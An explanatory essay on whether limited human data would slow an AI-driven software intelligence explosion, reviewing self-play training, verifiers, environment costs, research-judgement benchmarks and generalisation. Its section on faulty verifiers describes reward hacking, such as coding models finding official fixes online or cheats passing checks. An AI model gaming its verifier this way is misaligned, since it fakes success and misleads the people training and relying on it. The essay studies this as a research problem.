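If a model fails every attempt at a task, there is no correct answer to train on, and a pass-or-fail score can't show which attempts came closest. A task that the model always solves is no more useful, because the usual algorithms learn by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task. For a January 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build reinforcement learning environments. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore stop being useful as models improve, unlike text, which a lab can reuse in every experiment.

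The verifier doesn't have to be as capable as the model, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A model can multiply two large prime numbers and set the product as a puzzle. Recovering the primes may be far beyond the model, but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. Similarly, a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, while whoever writes the proof has to find the right steps among a vast number of possibilities. So a lab can set problems that none of its experts can solve and still recognise a correct answer. But difficulty alone is not enough, since practice at factoring numbers probably wouldn't make a model much better at AI research.

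### Models that set their own problems

The idea of a system that invents its own training tasks predates today's language models. The Gradient's *Software²* (2023) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on "artificial curiosity" and Jeff Clune's on AI that generates AI. The best-known success is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 and which learned by playing against itself. It reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi given only the rules of each game (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*).

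Board games suit this method unusually well because the rules determine who won, and a copy of the player is always an opponent of about the right strength. A language model needs substitutes for both the rules and the opponent.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one model both set and solve problems, with the programming language Python as the verifier. The model might write a program that adds up the three largest numbers in a list, and the input 4, 9, 1, 7. Python runs the program and gets 20. The model then sees only the program and 20, and has to find an input that produces 20. Python checks the answer by running the program on it. Other tasks ask for the output or for the program itself. As problem setter, the model gets no reward for a task that it always or never solves. Otherwise its reward is 1 minus the success rate, so the hardest tasks it can still solve earn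 the most.

This training raised the average score on coding and maths benchmarks by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4, against 48.6 for the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated maths examples. The smallest model seemed to plateau on tasks like those it practised, while the larger two kept improving.

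The "zero" in the name refers only to data added after pretraining. Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single trivial program, but the models were versions of Qwen2.5 already trained on a large amount of text and code. The starting model mattered a lot. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human-curated maths problems.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried to do without a verifier. It used two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct, and the question goes into the training set if between three and seven of the ten answers match it. If six of the answers are 42, for example, the Solver is trained to answer 42, whether or not that is right.

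Three rounds of this training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average maths score by about 6.5 points, but performance then fell. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round. Using GPT-4o as a checker, Huang and colleagues estimated that the share of majority answers that were correct dropped from 79% to 63% over the three rounds as the questions got harder.

Wrong answers probably don't fully explain the decline. On a separate check, the smallest model began to decline while about 71% of its training answers were correct, but the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the figure was below 50%. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of model collapse, in which the questions and answers become less varied. *R-Diverse* (2026) gives a more specific explanation. R-Zero penalises questions that share too many words with others in the same batch, but the Challenger can return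 to old questions in later batches or write questions that are worded differently but need the same reasoning.

Later projects changed the set-up. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger a small set of human examples to guide it, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves along with the Challenger and the Solver.

Training a model on R-Zero's AI-generated problems gave an average score about half a point lower than training the same model on human-labelled maths problems. But running R-Zero first and then training on the human-labelled problems beat training on those problems alone by 2.35 points, so the model seems to learn partly different things from the two kinds of data.

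### Self-play on real software

Results are better when models practise on something richer than puzzles they invent themselves. Wei and colleagues, mostly at Meta, had a 32-billion-parameter model practise on real software projects. In one role, the model breaks a project by removing code or undoing past changes, then weakens the tests so they no longer catch the bug. In the other, it receives the broken project and the missing tests, and must repair the code until all the tests pass. Automatic checks reject bugs that break nothing or include irrelevant changes, and failed repairs become new bugs to fix.

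The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It consistently scored higher than a version trained on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests. This is direct evidence that AI-made tasks can be better training data than human-made ones, at least for repairing code.

This doesn't show that models can manage without human data, because people wrote the projects, including the tests that the model weakened. When simply told to introduce a bug, the model mostly made trivial one-line changes, and the best results came from also undoing programmers' past changes. Wei and colleagues doubt that a model could get far with no outside material. They argue that somebody who only ever used a Python interpreter could learn all the intricacies of Python but not the knowledge contained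 in real software.

Gains also shrank in other software experiments. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) builds new tasks from records of a coding agent's earlier attempts. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose 3.6 points above its starting level after one round, 5.8 after two and 7.8 after three, so each round added less than the one before. In the same comparison, the gain from Absolute Zero's method, adapted to software, peaked at 2.4 points after two rounds and then declined.

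More human starting material does not seem to remove the plateau. *SWE-growth* (2026) trained an agent until its progress levelled off, using sets of 101, 400 and 1,000 source tasks. The agent scored 32.0% on SWE-Bench Pro with 101 tasks, 32.6% with 400 and 33.3% with 1,000. Between the smallest and largest sets, its score on a separate test of command-line work fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. This suggests the number of source tasks was not the main limit in that experiment, though tasks of a different kind might have helped more.

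A software intelligence explosion would require more than a few successful rounds of self-improvement. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that gains in one round do not guarantee gains in the next, and that errors can build up when feedback is unreliable. But nearly all the published experiments use small models and a fixed training method. In an explosion, AI researchers would also look for better methods whenever progress stalled.

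### Does the training add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. Sceptics argue that it only makes the model more likely to give good answers that it could already produce occasionally.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose the original model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and the trained model solves it in 50%. The trained model looks fifty times better on a single attempt, but the original model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training adds ability, the trained model should keep its lead even when both models get many attempts.

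Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran this test on Absolute Zero models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The trained models did better than the original models when given few attempts but worse when given many, which fits the sharpening view. The original models' lead was not statistically significant, however, so the result is stronger evidence that training added little than that it removed existing abilities. Chae and colleagues also found that the models' outputs became less varied during training, which would leave fewer new approaches for later rounds to reinforce.

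Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a model produces, so self-play cannot teach a solution that the original model had no chance of producing. This theoretical limit may not rule out much, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any sequence of words. In practice, the limit is whether a good answer turns up often enough for the lab to find it.

Sharpening can also let a model solve problems that it almost never could before. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate per step to 90%, it will complete the proof about 35% of the time, even though no single step is new to it. Its successful proofs can then become training data for longer ones. AlphaZero started by playing at random and became superhuman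 through many small improvements of this kind. It is unclear whether language models can keep improving this way for as long, and Chae and colleagues tested only one method on two small models.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Mathematics is now the clearest case of AI going beyond what people have done. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists several results from this year. AI systems proved that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another AI-generated proof settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. That proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once, many of them also in Lean.

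Nobody had proved these results before, so the models can't have copied the proofs from human data. A lab short of good data can now train its next model on correct proofs that no expert could have supplied. This is true even if, as a sceptic could argue, the individual ideas were all in the literature and the models only searched longer than a person would. Lean removes most of the risk of training on mistakes, although someone still has to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended.

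The proofs are strong evidence that AI can surpass the human record where a computer can check the answer. They are weaker evidence that AI-made training data was the cause, because the companies have not published how many of the practice problems people wrote, how much the models trained against a proof checker, or how much of the success came from extra computation while solving the problem. Genewein and colleagues think that data from models' own practice, in simulations and in the real world, may let labs overcome a shortage of high-quality data fairly smoothly.

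### Above the human-quality ceiling

In the Forethought essay, Davidson argues that nearly all past improvements in data quality moved data closer to the human-quality ceiling, the best that people and their work can readily supply. In each case, labs extracted quality that already existed somewhere. Filtering removes poor pages, and hiring former bankers adds better examples. Even an environment in which a model must recreate a complex program relies on the skill of the people who first wrote it.

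To train a model beyond the best existing examples, an AI system has to construct better ones itself. For instance, it would have to build an environment that teaches a model to write better software than any that exists. Davidson expects this to be harder than extracting examples from existing work, but possible, because setting and checking difficult problems is easier than solving them. He says human experts already build environments that produce data better than the best existing examples.

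A lab can construct better training examples by letting a model think for longer. Suppose a model gets 30% of a set of problems right when it answers at once, and 50% after an hour of reasoning. The lab trains a new version to immediately give the answers that took an hour. If the new version gets 45% right at once, another hour of reasoning might take it to 60%, and those answers become the next training set. This is the idea behind iterated distillation and amplification, in which longer thinking amplifies the model's ability and distillation trains the result into a model that needs less time.

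R-Zero is in effect a small version of this process. Taking a vote among ten answers is a simple substitute for thinking longer, and training on the winner is the distillation. It worked for up to three rounds before performance fell. Other such schemes may still work, since larger models lasted longer and a vote is a crude way to improve an answer. But the decline shows why a verifier is valuable, because it lets the lab throw out the errors before the next model learns them.

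Constructing examples also takes compute, which is scarce in a software intelligence explosion. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, mentions guesses that data generation already takes about 20% of the labs' compute. If generating data above the ceiling doubled that share to 40%, the compute left for everything else would fall by a quarter, from 80% to 60% of the total.

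Davidson expects only a single slowdown at the ceiling, which assumes that the handicap stays constant afterwards. He suggests the slowdown could be small, because labs have been approaching the ceiling in many fields for some time and software progress may not have slowed there. However, progress towards the ceiling is weak evidence about how hard it is to go above it in fields with no good verifier.

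### When the verifier is wrong

A model learns to do whatever earns a high score, which may not be what the lab wanted. People in the industry call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to it was the most important quality of an environment. A coding model might search online for the solution or find the official fix in a later version of the project. Wei and colleagues guarded against this by deleting the project's history and restoring the original tests before scoring each repair. One startup founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make an environment robust.

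As tasks get harder, cheating makes up a larger share of the answers that pass verification. Suppose a model cheats its way past the verifier in 2% of its attempts. If it solves the task honestly in 20% of attempts, about 9% of the passing answers are cheats. On a harder task that it solves honestly in only 1% of attempts, two-thirds of the passing answers are cheats. A verifier that was good enough for last year's model can therefore fill the next training set with bad examples, even if the model cheats no more often than before. Data better than human experts can produce comes from the hardest tasks, so it needs the best verifiers.

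A verifier can also miss part of what makes an answer good. Tests show whether a program gives the right results in the cases that somebody thought to include. Software maintainers also care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the design and will be easy to modify, so they might reject a change that passes every test because it duplicates existing code or will cause trouble later. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs. If the score doesn't reflect those trade-offs, training raises the pass rate without necessarily producing more code that a maintainer would accept.

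Labs can have another model grade the code against a list of criteria, but that model can make mistakes, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them. Grading errors matter for the feedback loop because automated researchers would build on their own code for many generations. In some other fields, only events in the outside world can show whether an answer was right, and a better grader would not solve that problem.

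### Who builds the environments?

People still do much of the work of making tasks and verifiers. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks costing $20,000. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, enough to buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each.

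Money is probably not the main limit. OpenAI alone expected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Mechanize estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of compute to train on each task, so an expensive task can be worth buying if a cheap one would waste that compute.

Skilled labour is harder to increase. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially difficult, but managing them and checking their work is. Labs also have to make sure that contractors aren't handing in a language model's answers. Peter McIntyre, chief executive of Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that experts themselves are scarce in some fields. His company builds environments for training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. It needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and the supply of such people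 is limited. He said that trying to scale up too quickly would "just produce slop".

Training tasks become less useful as models improve, so a faster feedback loop would need new tasks faster. If people had to write them all, a software intelligence explosion would soon be held up by how fast they could work. How much human data would slow an explosion therefore depends largely on whether AI can write the tasks instead.

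Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AutoDataBench*. They gave each of five AI agents an existing task and records of another model's six attempts at it. The agent had 45 minutes to write a new task that exposed the same weaknesses. The model had to solve the new task one to four times in six attempts, and the task could not be a disguised copy or have a broken verifier. No agent scored above 20 out of 100. The agents were fairly good at targeting the right weaknesses, but 75% to 85% of their tasks were too easy or too hard.

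Even so, the evidence suggests that a lab could already replace some expert labour with compute. A lab can automatically check whether a task is too easy or too hard by running the model on it. About one in five of the best-scoring agent's tasks had a suitable difficulty and no disqualifying defect, so a lab could generate about five tasks for each one it keeps. When Luo and colleagues gave the strongest agent four times as long, its score rose substantially and the cost of each usable task hardly changed.

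The agents' job was narrow, though, because people had already chosen the field, built the original task and decided what counted as success. To create training data better than human experts can produce, an AI system would need to make those decisions well by itself, with no human example of the result it was aiming for.

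## Is there enough human data about AI research itself?

A software intelligence explosion requires AI that can do AI research, even if it can't do most other jobs. There is plenty of code to train such an AI on, but there are few records of research decisions. Papers usually present the experiments that worked. They rarely mention ideas the team dropped, runs somebody stopped after an hour because the curve looked wrong, or exciting results that turned out to be noise.

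Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues in Transformer that a lack of human data about AI research will slow a software intelligence explosion. AI research requires many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of lines of research and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so even a very efficient learner would have nothing to learn it from.

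Reed thinks capturing this data would take months or years. His example is TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips. He suspects that even if every employee wore a camera, narrated their work and helped the AI when it got stuck, the company would need months of recordings to begin. The first attempt would fail, and people would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to stretch the takeoff by several years.

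Chip manufacturing is a hard case, but a software intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to master it. AI researchers do most of their work on computers, which can record it without cameras. The first attempt to train on those recordings could still fail. Reed bases his estimate of the delay on judgement rather than data.

Davidson concedes part of this in the Forethought essay, saying that data bottlenecks "might significantly delay" the automation of AI research. He thinks the delay depends on how well reinforcement learning generalises. If practice at coding and maths also makes a model better at planning experiments, a lab needs little data on planning. But the lab has to create data for most parts of the research process if each skill improves only with practice at that skill. He thinks generalisation is still fairly limited.

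### Learning from the lab's own researchers

An AI company has an advantage in automating AI research because it employs the people who do it. Davidson points out that the company can study where its AI systems fail at research and respond with demonstrations, tests or new environments. He makes this argument about an intelligence explosion that has already started, but it applies at least as well beforehand, when human experts do more of the work.

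Recordings would cover some skills much better than others. If a lab recorded 1,000 researchers for a year, it would get about two million hours of activity, full of small decisions such as which bug to fix first or when to stop a run. But if each researcher started four projects that year, the recordings would contain only 4,000 decisions about what to work on, and the lab might not know for another year whether some of them were right. Recordings also don't necessarily show why a researcher did something. According to Transformer, raw recordings of experts are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

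A lab can add structure by turning its records into tasks. *DesignTaste* (2026) describes the Tasteful Agent, a project in which Pan and colleagues find the points in engineering and research work where somebody had to choose what to do next. They show a model the situation at that point, without the outcome, and the model picks a course of action. They use these decision points to test models, but a lab that knows which choices turned out well could also train on them.

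Researchers also produce relevant data whenever they correct an AI agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's measurements from January to July 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention shows what an expert did when the agent needed help. As agents improve, there will be fewer corrections to learn from, but a larger share of them should concern the difficult decisions that are missing from other data.

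### How much research can agents already do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% over the same period for tasks of four to eight hours.

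The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. One might expect the reverse from the amount of published data, since code is abundant and few people write about monitoring training runs. This may be because a failing run often shows clear signs, while serving code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a company's own systems. Public code may be a poor guide to those systems. If so, "code" is too broad a category for deciding whether a lab has enough data.

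These figures show little about research judgement, because a researcher who asks an agent to run an experiment has already decided that it is worth running. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself says people are still central to AI development. The figures also don't show how much of the improvement since March came from human data, because OpenAI's models, tools and training environments could all have improved over the same months.

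### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research judgement separately from coding. It has eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and defending models against adversarial prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, does the programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI, and up to 120 hours in total.

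Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI models with 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

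The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a given result, but their best results have not improved as fast.

This is still the best evidence against Reed's view. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models may have become better at choosing experiments through general progress, without labs training them for it directly. If so, AI matched experts at a supposedly tacit skill without a large collection of expert examples. But AI companies don't publish enough about their training data to confirm this, and some may have bought or recorded such examples. A lab could find out by training two versions of a model, one with records of research decisions and one without, and comparing them on tasks like these.

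More thinking time may also improve research judgement without new human data. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It started to predict results and set conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its measured efficiency was 1.38 times as high and it cost 53% more, but the interval for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. A lab could train a model on the best of these records to give it the same habits without the extra thinking.

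Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A shortage of text can't be the whole explanation, since statistics textbooks cover random variation at length. Models may lack practice in situations where a lucky result misleads them. A lab could create such situations without recording experts.

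Research is harder without a clear score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn didn't show the models their scores or tell them how the scores would be calculated. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. But researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress, so performance without a score may matter more.

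The tasks also came with the problem already chosen. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to choosing a problem by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, even though the study kept only the pairs with the clearest preferences.

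Human data is harder to replace here. A lab can run two experiments and see which does better, but finding out which of two research programmes was more valuable may take years. Baig and colleagues therefore had to treat expert opinion as the correct answer. Training a model this way would require many more expert ratings, and the model would learn the experts' mistakes along with their insight.

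### Starting without all the data

AI can speed up research a great deal before it learns every research skill, because people can supply the judgement it lacks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

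The effect on individual researchers must be larger, because progress also depends on compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that Anthropic's researchers may be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Staff have informally reported a figure of about 12 times.

If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research labour can't speed up more than tenfold, even if AI does the rest instantly. If AI learns enough judgement to reduce the human share to a fiftieth, the limit rises to fiftyfold. So a lack of data on research judgement could limit the speed-up without preventing a large one. The feedback loop would start gradually, and the last few skills AI learned would matter far more than their share of the working day suggests.

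METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much a shortage of data is slowing Anthropic down.

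### The paradigm tax

Even a complete record of today's research would go out of date once AI systems changed how research works. Davidson starts from the point where a company's AI systems alone could make as much progress as its human researchers alone. He expects the AI systems at that point to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than people, but still to need far more data to learn something new.

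The AI systems' research skill would depend heavily on what people have written about current methods. A model is trained on the original Transformer paper and also on an enormous number of tutorials, questions, answers and programs that use the idea in different settings. If the AI systems invented a better architecture, there would be no tutorials or public code for it, and nobody would have found the common mistakes. Existing training environments might also teach habits that no longer help. The AI systems could therefore do better research with the old architecture than with the new one, and might even fall back below human level.

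Davidson thinks that writing a paper about a new architecture and adding the paper to the next model's training data would help less than people expect, because a model that needs thousands of examples won't learn much from one. The lab would have to generate a large and varied body of text and code in which AI systems explain the architecture, use it, make mistakes and correct them. Generating this data takes compute that the lab could otherwise use for experiments.

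A company would adopt a new method only if the benefit exceeded this cost. It would therefore pass over some promising methods, which would also slow progress.

TasteVal provides little evidence on the size of the tax. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. None contained a major component missing from the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The human experts invented nothing either, so this doesn't show that AI is less original than people. But it does mean that AI matched the experts using inherited methods, where the tax doesn't apply.

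Limited data about AI research may already be slowing AI companies somewhat, because they keep many of their best methods secret. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were meant to remove information that could help competitors, which suggests that its researchers know useful things that aren't in the public literature. AI has still sped up their work, but those researchers can explain the methods to the AI systems and correct their mistakes, and they presumably wrote much of the company's internal code. An automated lab would eventually have to work without that help.

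### How often would a lab have to pay?

Davidson gives two reasons why the slowdown from limited human data wouldn't stop an explosion from accelerating. First, every new paradigm would start without a literature, so each would be about as hard to master as the last. Second, a lab could find a way for AI to learn new methods from little data, which would solve the problem for good.

If the lab instead had to use compute to teach its AI systems every new method, the compute needed would rise with the pace of invention. Suppose that teaching them one major method takes 5% of the lab's compute for a month. One new method every five months would then use an average of 1% of the lab's compute, five a month would use 25%, and twenty a month would use all of it.

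But better software should also reduce the compute needed to teach each new method. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can generate and train on roughly twice as much text. In the earlier example from Chan and colleagues, each doubling makes progress only 31% faster. If new methods arrive 31% faster and each takes half as much compute to teach, the share of compute used for teaching falls by about a third. The share would rise only if the text needed per method grew by more than half with every doubling. Davidson's claim that the tax wouldn't keep growing therefore seems reasonable, even if the lab never eliminates it completely.

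A constant tax could still hold back progress a lot if the acceleration was weak. If the tax slowed progress by a quarter, the lab in Chan and colleagues' example would return to its old pace after about one doubling of software efficiency. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, it would need more than eight doublings, but acceleration in their model lasts for only about seven, so progress would accelerate, as Davidson says, without ever regaining the pace it had before the tax.

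Repeatedly restating a paper on a new method would probably help only up to a point, as Kim and colleagues found when they had a model rewrite web pages. Synthetic text also tends to work best when mixed with human text, which wouldn't exist for a new method. Roberts and colleagues found an exception for maths and code, and AI research consists largely of both, but their model was rewriting pages written by people.

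A lab could also generate new information by trying the method out. In TasteVal, each run is a series of experiments that can use up to 40 hours on an H100. Ten thousand runs of that length would take 400,000 H100-hours, or about 0.6% of the compute in a current frontier training run if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At Jaffe and Sherburn's average of $282 for each Opus 5.5 run, the 10,000 runs would cost about $2.8 million. The lab could learn which versions of the method work and which mistakes are common, at least at small scale. Learning how the method behaves in a very large model would be much more expensive.

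Alternatively, AI systems could read about the new method each time they use it. Davidson says that models already learn much more efficiently from text in their context than from training, though with some large weaknesses. This should work well for one method. A 100,000-token manual would add a fifth to the roughly 500,000 tokens a model uses to do a researcher's day of work. But ten manuals would take twice as many tokens as the work itself, and the model would have to combine ideas it had never practised using. Reusing text the model has already processed makes this cheaper. A small change of this kind cut Jaffe and Sherburn's costs for the model under test about fivefold, with no loss of performance.

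To avoid having to train its AI extensively on each new method, the lab would need AI that learns new methods as efficiently as people do. But that might itself require an unfamiliar learning method, which AI systems would have to develop while they were still bad at working with unfamiliar methods. Reed says in Transformer that inventing new paradigms is probably what automated researchers will be worst at. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 are evidence against a general inability to go beyond the literature, but a proof checker could confirm many of those results, while a new learning method may have to be tested in large training runs. Human researchers could help at this stage because they need only a few papers to understand a new idea. Davidson expects them to remain useful until fairly deep into the explosion.

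Before a software intelligence explosion began, a lab could measure how much worse a model's research on a technique is when it has little human writing to learn from. The lab could remove every reference to an important technique, such as mixture of experts, from a training corpus and train a model on the rest. It would then give the model the original paper and compare its research on that technique with that of a model trained on the full literature. Repeating the test with later models would show whether they were getting better at learning new methods from a single description. If they were not, the lack of human data would continue to hamper research on each new method.

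## Can AI become broadly capable without fresh data from the outside world?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research would not lead quickly to superintelligence in most other fields. An automated lab can observe its own AI systems doing research and see where they fail, but it can't observe a hospital ward or a courtroom in the same way. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself only against tests in a data centre would keep scoring higher without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

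He doesn't deny that AI can speed up AI research, and he treats code as an exception to most of his argument. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually but doubts that a data centre could produce it with little contact with the rest of the economy.

### Does practice on one task help with others?

Reed's premise is that AI gets good at what it has had the chance to practise. He points out that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to work as a lawyer. Mechanize says an engineer spends a week building each environment to fix a single failure in a frontier model. That expense would make little sense if skills transferred easily from one task to another.

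*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) draws a similar conclusion from the environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel, because people don't have to rehearse with every program they might need before they start work. But Patel also mentions that developers may pay for these environments because teaching a common skill once costs less than having every copy of a model learn it on the job. So the spending shows that practice is worth buying, but it doesn't show how little a model would learn without it.

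In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in one of five simulated settings at a time, including a web shop, a household and a crafting game. On average, training raised the model's score by about 41 points in the setting it trained in, but by only about 3 points in the others. Training in a simple grid world cut the web-shop score from 29 to 10. Skills did carry over within a setting, though. Training on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60 points.

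*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which scores in unfamiliar settings fell as training went on. It also found that training tasks don't have to look realistic to help elsewhere. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared a model for a simulated science lab better than a simulated household did, although the household looks much more like the lab. The settings that helped most elsewhere had a lot of information for the model to sort through and usually required long plans. This is encouraging for an AI lab that has to invent its own tasks.

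The choice of training subject also matters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports statistical guarantees on how well a model trained in one of four subjects performs in the others. The guarantees improved for nine of the twelve pairs of training and test subjects, and training on maths helped in every other subject. Training on database queries was much less useful, and gave the worst result when the model was tested on maths.

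*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on tasks with checkable answers to training on open-ended prompts scored by a model of human preferences. Training on checkable tasks improved reasoning, but its benefit to conversation levelled off far below that of open-ended training. Open-ended training also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. Data about what people prefer may therefore be harder to replace than data about what is correct.

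Reed's premise looks roughly right for small models trained on a few tasks, but it may not hold for frontier models, which train on far more. Xi and colleagues got better overall results when they mixed their settings. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says the labs are betting mainly on training with millions of tasks in thousands of environments. Patel calls it an open question whether spending a trillion dollars on environments, instead of billions, would produce an AI that could handle almost anything.

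### Work that leaves no record

If practice matters this much, labs need something for models to practise on, and Reed argues that the web doesn't provide it for most jobs. It contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps involved in doing the work. A training set could include every book on negotiation but very few complete negotiations. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is different because the code people put online is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to make AI as good at coding as it is now. He thinks most other occupations still lack a comparable source of data.

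The usual reply is that AI will become able to learn from less data. Reed answers that even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data. That is true, but few occupations have no relevant data. Medical students, for example, read about anatomy before they operate, and would presumably need more practice if they hadn't. A sufficiently efficient learner might get most of what it needs from descriptions and the rest from a little experience. The disagreement is then about how much experience it would need and how quickly a lab could get it.

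### Can a lab simulate the missing practice?

Reed doubts that AI systems in a data centre could tell whether they were improving at a task they had never seen done. He notes that even in coding, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A lab that wanted a model to win elections could measure progress only with its own test of electioneering, and a higher score might mean that the model had learned the quirks of the test.

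Patel adds that an easily checked task may still be hard to practise, because it also has to be "grindable", meaning that a lab can run it thousands of times from the same starting point. It is easy to check whether an order on Amazon went through, but Amazon would soon block a thousand AI agents trying the same checkout. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason AI had improved more slowly at using computers than at writing code. He expects the problem to ease once AI can build accurate copies of websites by itself.

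Nobody can copy a jury or an electorate that way. A lawsuit or a new business may also take years to succeed or fail, and the lab can't go back and change one decision to see what difference it would have made.

A model could instead learn its own simulator from a small amount of real experience. Patel's example is EfficientZero, which would probably beat a person at an unfamiliar Atari game if both had two hours of practice. It played dozens of simulated games for each step in the real game. Patel calls the equivalent for ordinary work "dreaming" and considers it much more speculative, because the world is harder to simulate than a game.

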